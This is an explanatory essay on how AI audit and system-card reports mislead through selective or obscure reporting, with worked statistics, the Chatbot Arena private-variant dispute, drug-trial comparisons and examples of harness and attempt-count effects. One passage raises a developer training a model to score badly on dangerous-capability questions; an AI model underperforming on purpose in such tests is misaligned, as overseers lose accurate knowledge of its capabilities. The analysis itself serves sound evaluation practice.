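# Selective and obscure reporting of AI evaluation results: how technically sound audits can mislead

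## What is an AI audit report, and who relies on it?

An AI audit is a formal assessment of an AI system by the company that built it or by another organisation. Every audit uses one or more evaluations, which are tests or studies of the system, and usually ends in a document that presents their results. Most people who depend on an audit see only this document or someone else's summary of it. The document can mislead them even when the testers did their work well, because it leaves out unfavourable results or lacks the detail needed to interpret the results it includes.

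### The main terms

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts testing as an audit only if an organisation carries it out systematically. A government institute that spends three weeks on a planned series of tests is conducting an audit, but a researcher who tries out a chatbot over a weekend is not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include examining a company's records and practices, such as how it protects its models from theft.

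Evaluations come in several forms. In a benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of questions, say 200 on chemistry, and receives a score. In a red-teaming exercise, testers attack the model, for instance by looking for prompts that get it to write malware. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well two groups of volunteers do a task, one with the model's help and the other with only an internet search.

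An evaluation report is any document that contains the results of such work. Many are private. Staufer and colleagues include reports that outside testers write for AI companies and reports that companies write for themselves. The public report most readers see is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes about a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes these cards as public documentation of the developer's safety testing. A card might include the share of requests for malware that the model refused.

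Third-party evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR, are organisations that test AI systems they did not develop. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, expects them to help confirm safety claims and to add independence and expertise. But Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an evaluation.

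A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is everything testers do to bring out what the model can do, such as the prompts they write, the tools they allow and the number of attempts they give it. A model that fails a programming problem on the first try may solve it once testers let it run its own code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that without effective elicitation, testers risk badly misjudging a model, often by missing abilities it has but does not display under default settings.

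A baseline is a comparison score, often that of human experts. Without one, readers can't tell whether 10% on an unfamiliar test is good or bad. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a fair human baseline should have people do the same tasks under the same conditions as the model, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools.

A rule-out claim is a claim that test results show a model lacks a dangerous capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an example in which an imaginary developer records in advance how it will interpret a model's score. A score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. The developer reasons that the test is probably much easier than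 real laboratory work, so a model that fails it would very likely fail at the work. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of the dangerous skill, and the developer would have to test further.

### The readers

Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders such as users, insurers, investors and policymakers need to know whether a developer's safety claims are true. The outsiders who benefit most from an audit report are often the least able to check it. A bank or government agency can rely on a shared independent assessment instead of testing a model itself, and an insurer needs comparable information about different developers before it can price their risks.

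It is less clear how much policymakers use these reports today. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, whose answers suggested that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers have little time or technical background and tend to read the reports at a high level. Their limited use of the reports reduces the harm a misleading one can do in government for now, but the officials who do rely on one are probably relying on its headline findings.

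### From the tests to a decision

Staufer and colleagues divide evaluation into three stages: designing it, running it, and publishing the results in some form. An invented case shows how an evaluation can be designed and run well but reported badly.

A developer hires a third-party evaluator to find out whether a new model has expert-level skill at troubleshooting biology experiments. The evaluator designs a test of 100 short-answer questions. Undergraduates who are allowed to search the web score 60% on it. The evaluator and developer agree in writing to rule out the dangerous skill only if the model scores below 60% in every run. The evaluator then runs the test three times.

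| Version of the model | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Release version, safeguards on | None | 41% |
| Safeguards off | None | 56% |
| Safeguards off | Web search | 71% |

With its safeguards on, the model refused 25 of the questions, which accounts for most of the gap between 41% and 56%. With web search, which the undergraduates also had, the model beat them comfortably. Under the agreed rule, nobody can rule out that the model has the skill.

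The evaluator's full record is large. The International Network recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, logs from any AI model that graded the answers, and a record of the exact model version and settings and every configuration they tried and discarded.

The evaluator uses this record to write a thirty-page report for the developer. It contains all three scores, the conditions of each run, the undergraduates' use of web search, and a recommendation to test further. It omits little of importance except the individual answers, without which a reader can't tell whether the 29 wrong answers in the best run were nearly right or nonsense.

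The developer's system card has room for one paragraph, which gives a single score, 56%, beside the undergraduates' 60%. It omits two of the runs, the agreed rule, the recommendation, the margin of error, and the fact that the students could search the web while the model could not. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, shows why the margin of error matters with the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, the range of scores to expect if testers repeated the evaluation with similar questions. A similar calculation for 56 right answers gives about 46% to 65%. That range includes 60%, so the result doesn't clearly show that the model is worse than the undergraduates.

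The press office then writes that "in independent testing of its laboratory skills, the model scored below undergraduates". This statement also omits the numbers and the fact that the test covered only troubleshooting. An official deciding whether to demand more testing before release checks the press statement against the system card, finds that they agree, and demands none, although the evaluator had recommended it.

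Some loss of detail along the way is unavoidable, and some is appropriate. The Canadian department suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. But someone has to keep track of who received what. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain the timeline from running a test to releasing its results, which audiences received results at each stage, and whether any evaluations of earlier versions of the model went unreported.

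### Selective and obscure reporting

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish and which to withhold based on what the results were. If the developer left out the 71% because it was high, that was selective. If the developer had decided before any testing to publish only runs without tools for all its models, the omission would not be selective, although the card could still mislead.

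Obscure reporting means publishing a result with too little detail, or in too vague or complex a form, for a competent reader to tell what it shows. The 56% is in the system card, but nobody can interpret it without knowing that the students had web search. The press statement is obscure because it is vague. A developer can also obscure a result by surrounding it with too much material, for example by printing the 71% in an unlabelled chart on page 190.

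Selective and obscure reporting often occur together, as they do here, but a careful reader can detect obscure reporting more easily. An expert who sees a score without a margin of error or any mention of tools knows to ask for those details, but nothing in the report would lead the expert to ask about a run that the developer never mentioned.

### The central claim and its limits

In an April 2025 paper on AI audits, Staufer and colleagues argued that technically rigorous evaluations can offer little useful insight if people report them selectively or obscurely. Their introduction describes such evaluations as potentially "uninformative or even actively misleading". They draw on older work about transparency, add that developers have a vested interest in favourable results, and propose a reporting template, the audit card, as a remedy.

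Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the stronger wording might suggest. They reviewed earlier papers, graded published evaluation reports and governance frameworks, and interviewed experts, but they did not measure what readers came to believe. One worked case is enough to show that reporting can mislead, but a count of missing details cannot show how often real audit reports do so, or how badly.

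The grading also covered only how thoroughly a report was written, not how well the tests were carried out. A report that disclosed having no outside review, and justified this, would have received full marks for that item. McCaslin and colleagues accept the same limit for their standard, which a report can meet even if its evaluations are highly flawed, though good reporting lets readers see those flaws.

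### Three other failures

An audit can go wrong for reasons unrelated to selective or obscure reporting. A test may be invalid, meaning it does not measure what its designers intended. If the 100 questions had been textbook trivia, the official could not have learned from even the fullest report whether the model could rescue a failed experiment.

A reported result may be fabricated, as when the evaluator logged 71% and somebody writes 51%. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen deliberately manipulated the emissions data and testing of its diesel cars.

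Or the developer may have tuned the model to pass the test. The International Network cautions that systems trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher on it than they would on unseen material. On a test for dangerous skills, a developer has the opposite incentive and might train the model to do badly on those particular questions. The score would then be accurate but reveal little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

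The invented case is different because the evaluator already has the right answer on file, and the official would have made a different decision after reading it. The boundary between faults of design and faults of reporting is less clear for elicitation. If the evaluator had never tried web search, the 56% would come from a weak test of what the model can do, which is a fault of design. A competent reader could allow for that if the system card made clear that the model had no tools. Failing to make this clear would be a fault of reporting as well.

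### What counts as misleading

No one in the invented case needs to have lied. The system card's author may have been short of space, and the press officer may never have seen the 71%. The official is just as wrong whether or not anyone lied, so a useful definition of "misleading" has to include the effect on the reader.

US consumer law has a definition of deception, which regulators developed mainly for selling and advertising. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finds deception when a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive or that anyone was actually deceived, although proof of intent can help establish materiality.

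The FTC judges a message by its effect on the group it addresses, so an advertisement to doctors has to be fair to someone with a doctor's knowledge. It also does not hold a company responsible for every foolish reading. Calling a pastry "Danish" is not deceptive merely because a few people will think it came from Denmark. Both principles carry over well to audit reports, which should be judged by their effect on a competent reader, meaning someone who has the intended audience's usual knowledge and reads with reasonable care.

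The definition covers only material omissions. The FTC accepts that leaving something out is not always deceptive, even where consumers would have benefited from it. The official in the invented case did not need the version number of the test software, but the 71% would have changed the decision, so leaving it out was a material omission.

The developer's system card, which gives the 56% figure and leaves out the 71%, is what American securities law calls a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, which are true as far as they go but lack critical qualifying information, from pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing at all. An investor alert from LKS (2024) quotes the Court's comparison, in which a child who ate a whole cake can keep quiet about it, a pure omission, or tell his parents he had dessert, a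 half-truth.

Printing the missing number somewhere may not fix this. The FTC warns that accurate information in the body of an advertisement may fail to correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. A busy official with a 200-page system card may likewise read only the headline results.

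## How can leaving out some results mislead when the rest are correct?

A correct result can mislead because its meaning depends partly on how someone chose it from the available results. In the invented case, the developer's system card accurately reported the 56% but left out the 71%.

### Four passes out of ten

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and its developer runs ten independent tests on it. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. The developer then publishes a report with four genuine passes.

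How worried a reader should be depends on what the reader knows about the other six tests. The reader can calculate the probability that the model is unsafe with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Because safe and unsafe models start out equally likely, this is the probability that an unsafe model would lead to this report, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability that a safe model would lead to it.

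| What the reader knows | Chance of this report if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the developer ran only four tests | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 | 9% |
| Knows the developer ran ten and publishes four passes whenever it has them | 0.99999 | 0.828 | 45% |
| Sees that the other six were failures | 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶ = 0.00000066 | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 | 99.9% |

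The trusting reader in the top row does the arithmetic correctly and uses only true results, but is wrong about how many tests there were.

The wary reader in the middle row knows that this report will appear whenever a model passes at least four of the ten tests. A safe model almost always does. An unsafe model has a 50% chance of passing each test. Only 176 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of passes and failures contain fewer than four passes, so an unsafe model passes at least four tests 83% of the time. Because both kinds of model usually produce this report, reading it barely moves the wary reader from the 50% they started with.

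If 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe models went through this process, about 1,828 would get a report with four passes. Of those, 828 would be unsafe, while the trusting reader would expect about 160 to be.

Readers can be appropriately skeptical only if they know that ten tests took place and how the developer chooses which ones to publish. In one economic theory, readers treat silence as bad news, but they can hardly do so if they don't know that results are missing.

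Real tests are rarely independent. If one trick gets past a model's safeguards, a similar one probably will too, so ten real tests provide less information than ten coin tosses, and the exact percentages would change.

### The best of several tries

A developer can also choose among versions of a model. Suppose it has k equally good variants, each with a test score equal to its true ability plus some luck, and it publishes the highest score.

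The highest of k scores falls below a value x only if all k scores do. If each score independently falls below x with probability F(x), all k do with probability F(x)ᵏ, which is smaller. For example, if a single variant has a 90% chance of scoring below x, the best of ten variants has only a 35% chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) proves that the highest score is greater on average than a single score whenever there are at least two variants and scores vary by chance. The average difference equals the area between the curves F(x) and F(x)ᵏ.

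If the luck follows a bell curve, the excess grows like this:

| Number of equally good variants | Average excess of the highest score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Testing ten variants instead of one raises the expected best score by about 1.5 standard deviations, while going from ten to 50 adds only another 0.7. The same arithmetic applies when a model gets several attempts at each task and only the best one counts.

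On a test for dangerous skills, the developer wants a low score, and the lowest of k scores falls as far below the average as the highest rises above it, on average. Suppose a score below 60% on a 100-question test rules the skill out, and a model would score 65% in the long run. Its score on any one test would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. If the developer ran ten versions of the test with fresh questions each time and published only the lowest score, it could expect to report about 58%, a real result that would wrongly rule the skill out.

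Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true ability and luck each vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer of ten variants would be about 22 points above the average, and about 11 of those points would remain on a retest.

A top score can mislead even when no results are hidden. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that whichever model tops a public leaderboard has probably been lucky as well as good, a pattern statisticians call the winner's curse. The paper proposes correcting the scores for this and publishing a range of plausible ranks for each model. But this kind of correction requires knowing how many candidates there were, and private testing conceals that number.

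### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, whose operator is now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often visitors will prefer one to the other. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of the time.

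Singh and colleagues found that several developers were testing unreleased variants on the site under code names, with no obligation to publish the scores. To count the variants, they collected 5,864 pairings between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. They traced 27 variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, plus another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models at the time. These counts are estimates because models are sometimes wrong about who made them. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

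The researchers couldn't see the hidden variants' scores, so they ran an experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

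Arena disputed much of this. It said the copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. By its own analysis, a developer that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It said a simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for.

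Arena's argument about the size of the gain is stronger. The copies' margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. Arena's own figures imply about 10 points. Neither number is close to 100. The revised paper is also inconsistent about its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

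But the main complaint holds even though the margins of error overlap. If the gap between two identical models is noise, a developer that submits both and publishes only the higher score can rise in the rankings by chance. In this case, it would have passed four competitors.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every variant's score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena chose a milder remedy. LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* marked a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived after release, but only if more than ten variants had been tested privately in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) has no such threshold, and a score based on anonymous votes from before release stays preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired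 models and requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested.

Fresh votes help because the winner's earlier luck doesn't carry over to them. They help less if the old votes still count, in which case adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would cut an 11-point bias to about 7 points.

As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw a variant partway through. It does not require anyone to publish how many variants lost or what they scored.

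### Choosing which tests to report

A developer with only one model can get a similar effect by choosing among benchmarks. A clear demonstration comes from time-series forecasting, where a model predicts the next values in a sequence, such as monthly tourist arrivals. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting models on different small selections from 13 datasets. There are 715 ways to pick four datasets from 13.

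Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. By choosing four datasets carefully, an author could make six of the 13 models (46%) come out best and 77% reach the top three. With three datasets, the figures rise to 54% and 92%. With six, it is harder to make the wrong model look best, but 77% of the models can still reach the top three. One well-known model, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and an author could present it as the best on as many as five datasets.

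These percentages describe what selective reporting makes possible, not how often authors do it. Roque and colleagues also count accidental choices as cherry-picking, since an unrepresentative set of datasets can make a model look better than it is even when no one intended it.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how reporting results on only selected datasets can make a bad method look good. It describes a deliberately foolish way to compare two time series, which discards the first quarter of each before measuring the distance between them. This method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets hand-picked from the archive, but it performed poorly across the whole archive.

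Chatbot developers can also choose among dozens of benchmarks, as Lawrence Chan noted in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). When OpenAI announced GPT-4o that year, it gave results for only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to announce Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, but the omissions alone don't prove that it had. Chan also found that the specific scores in announcements are almost always correct, even where the headline claims mislead.

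A developer can combine the two methods and choose a different variant for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Every number in a table made this way could be accurate even though no single model produced them all.

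Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't widespread. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities from nine benchmarks that leading AI companies report and, separately, from ten that they don't. If the companies were hiding poor scores, or training their models for the tests they planned to report, the models should look better on the reported benchmarks. The study found no statistically significant sign of this. But it counted a benchmark as reported if any leading company had published a score on it even once, so the comparison could easily miss a company leaving out one weak model's score on a benchmark.

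### How much selection distorted drug trials

Measuring the effect of selective reporting properly requires a complete set of results to compare with the published ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a set for new medicines in the United States. A drug company must register every trial it intends to use to support an application, state in advance how it will measure success, and submit the results even if they are unfavorable.

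Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what medical journals published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 were published as if they had been positive, and three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA considered only 51% positive.

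The drugs also looked stronger than they were. The researchers measured each drug's effect as the difference between average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the spread among patients. The overall effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

In the FDA's own data, the effect was 0.37 when only the trials that reached a journal were included. So the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the extra 0.10, and changes within the published articles for the remaining 0.04. For nine of the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, the article left out the disappointing main result. For the other two, it gave a more flattering result greater prominence.

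Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had withheld the unfavorable trials or the journals had rejected them. The drugs beat the placebo on average in the FDA's files too, so selective publication did not create the whole effect.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of the negative trials of the older drugs, on a slightly different count from the one in 2008. The inflation in the drugs' apparent effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and vanished when the researchers included only the doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. They thought new rules on trial registration had probably played a major role in the improvement,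 but that lawsuits and public criticism might have brought much of it anyway.

The trials of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, closely resemble the example of the ten tests. The FDA had seven on file, and journals published the two that succeeded but none of the five that failed.

The 32% figure was measured for one class of drugs and is not an estimate for AI audits. It may be high even for psychiatry. Similar studies of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety also found bias, but less of it, according to the follow-up.

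### When leaving results out is harmless

Suppose the developer with ten tests picks four at random before running any, and commits to publishing those four results whatever they are. If the model passes all four, the probability that it is unsafe is 9%, as the trusting reader thought. The other six results would still be useful, but the developer left them out without knowing whether the model would fail those tests, so a reader who doesn't know about them isn't misled.

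A developer can bias a report even if it decides which tests to include before running any of them. For example, it may expect a new model to do badly at chemistry because its previous model did, and leave out the chemistry test for that reason. To avoid this bias, the choice of which tests to report has to be independent of what the developer expects as well as of the results it has seen.

Developers can also choose freely among variants if they test the winner again. A company might try 27 variants in private, pick the best and run it on fresh questions. Publishing only the new score doesn't exaggerate what the chosen model can do, provided the company publishes that score even if it's disappointing. Leaving out a duplicate run that gave the same result does no harm either.

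Readers may be unable to tell a harmless selection of results from a biased one. *The UCR Time Series Archive* makes this point about papers that use only part of the archive. Their authors may have picked the datasets before computing any results, or afterwards to make their method look better, and an outsider has almost no way to find out which. Turner and colleagues could identify the 11 trials that journals presented as positive only because the FDA already had the companies' original plans on file.

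## How does missing method detail change what a score means?

Several real reports have left out details as important as the undergraduates' web search in the invented case. Sometimes the developer or an outsider later supplied the missing detail, so readers can see how much it mattered.

### Human scores for comparison

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on six sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The company ran each set 100 times and shuffled the answer choices in case the model favored certain positions. It published the average scores in a chart beside those of earlier Gemini models. The new model beat the earlier ones on every set, but the chart had no human scores.

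In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti added published scores from human experts to this chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six sets, and on the other three the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. Readers of Google's chart could see that the new model outperformed the old one, but they needed the expert scores to see that it also did roughly as well as experts, or better, on everything Google had chosen to show.

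Reed and colleagues point out that the redrawn chart also has a flaw. The human experts answered a harder version of the virology questions than the model did, so that comparison overstates the model's performance relative to theirs.

The human scores also don't prove that Google was wrong to conclude that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Google considers the knowledge in these questions necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. If that's right, a low score would have been reassuring, but a high score leaves the question mostly open. Google based its conclusion mainly on open-ended questions, on which its experts judged that the model didn't consistently help with every key step, but it described those results only in words. Readers who know how well human experts do on the test can see that the six published numbers don't support ruling out dangerous capabilities, and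 that they have to take the judgment of Google's experts on trust.

### Answer format

OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same score as the older o1. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models on the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score the easier version allowed, which would have hidden the improvement.

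A simplified example shows why the harder format widens the gap between the models' scores. Suppose each question lists five statements, and a model gets credit only if it judges all five correctly. If it judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability q⁵. A model that judges about 81% of statements correctly would score 35%, and one that judges about 85% correctly would score 44%, so a roughly four-point difference in accuracy on statements becomes a nine-point difference in score.

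OpenAI's omission was mild. It stated that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. The early version of the test also had slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change. However, OpenAI did not warn that the format could affect the comparison. It gave a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, another test in the same report, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

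OpenAI has since made question formats easier to spot. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) includes the headings "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" and "ProtocolQA Open-Ended".

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them, but it didn't include a sample question. Reed and colleagues note that readers therefore couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, or whether a general summary would have counted as a correct answer. They suggest publishing one example with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. One example would tell readers a good deal about how hard the test was and reveal little to developers who might train on it.

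### Number of attempts

Suppose a model completes a task with probability p on any one try, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that it succeeds at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 15% chance of completing each task on a single try, and the tries are independent, its chance of completing a task at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A developer could truthfully report that the same model completes 15% of tasks or 80% of them.

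Readers can't convert one number into the other unless they know how successes are spread across tasks. The three models shown below all have an average success rate of 15% on a single try.

| Success rate on each task | Tasks completed in one try | Tasks completed in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 15% on every task | 15% | 80% |
| 30% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 15% | 49% |
| 100% on 15% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 15% | 15% |

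The way attempts are counted can greatly change a score, as Google's only test of Gemini 2.5 Pro's skill at AI research shows. The test, RE-Bench, consists of machine-learning problems that each take a human practitioner several hours. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Google first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. In the model card it updated on May 9, 2025, Google gives the score as 0.73 and says it recalculated the result "using METR's methodology".

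It's a coincidence that this looks so much like the jump from 15% to 80%. An RE-Bench score measures how good a model's solutions are compared with a good human-written one, which scores 1, rather than the share of tasks the model completes. Extra attempts raise the score because the best one counts, just as testing extra variants raised a developer's best score on Chatbot Arena.

In its updated card, Google reports the 0.73 but also writes that the model achieves roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average, and it cites the model's "poor median performance" as a reason to think the model couldn't speed up AI research much. Both figures could be right if the lower one describes a typical attempt and the higher one the best of several, but Google doesn't explain the difference or state how many attempts the model had.

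Google did disclose two other differences. It left out two of the seven tasks because they require internet access, which it doesn't allow in these tests for security reasons. It also warned that its scores were "not precisely comparable" with those of the benchmark's creators, because its internal infrastructure was different. That warning is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether Google's scores are likely to be too high or too low, or by how much.

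The right number of attempts depends on what the reader wants to know. A hacker can attempt ten break-ins and see immediately which one worked, so the chance of at least one success matters most. Someone following a model's laboratory advice may not find out for weeks that it was bad, and may never learn which step was wrong, so the success rate on a single try is more relevant.

Stein-Perlman criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for giving their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic had previously planned to allow ten and count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once. It reasoned that if a model passes a task 10% of the time, someone can probably improve it until it passes much more often. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts would pass 65% of the time when given ten.

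### The software around the model

A model takes a test through software, often called a harness, that passes it the questions, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to the test's creators at ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

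ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people, not simply the share of games it wins. OpenAI investigated the harness after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record grew too long.

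OpenAI changed both settings, letting the model keep its reasoning and replacing the deletions with summaries of earlier play. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with both kinds of harness and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others:

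| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted harness, the model did better with its reasoning effort set to "none" than at maximum effort with the standard harness. The choice of harness also determines how much the next model seems to have improved. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score rose by 7.6 points with the standard harness but by only 0.1 points with the adapted one, where the score had almost no room left to rise.

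Both harnesses are legitimate. OpenAI argues that a test always measures the harness along with the model, and that its own settings match the ones it uses in its products. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that using one standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a rule-out claim, the adapted harness matters more, since someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the best available software.

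A score quoted without its setup can mislead readers. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9% without naming the harness. Many news stories then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement, but 37 points smaller than the one reported.

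TNW also reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. In ARC Prize's results, the model scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. If OpenAI replaced 98.6% with 99.9%, it picked the best of several results, though the change was small.

Even a reader who knows the full setup can draw too broad a conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. According to TNW, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to support a claim that it had reached artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize called the result a milestone but declined to draw that conclusion, because the test covers a narrow range of games with fixed rules.

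### How hard the testers tried

The harness is one part of elicitation, and outsiders usually know little about the rest. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, collected examples from mid-2025 in which elicitation seemed poor. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. The evaluator METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, which exceeds Anthropic's score for that model by ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

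Anthropic told readers that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allowed that Anthropic might have had a good reason for its approach. Judging by Google's rescoring, METR and Anthropic may instead have counted attempts differently. So Anthropic either underestimated its model or measured something else, and readers could not tell which.

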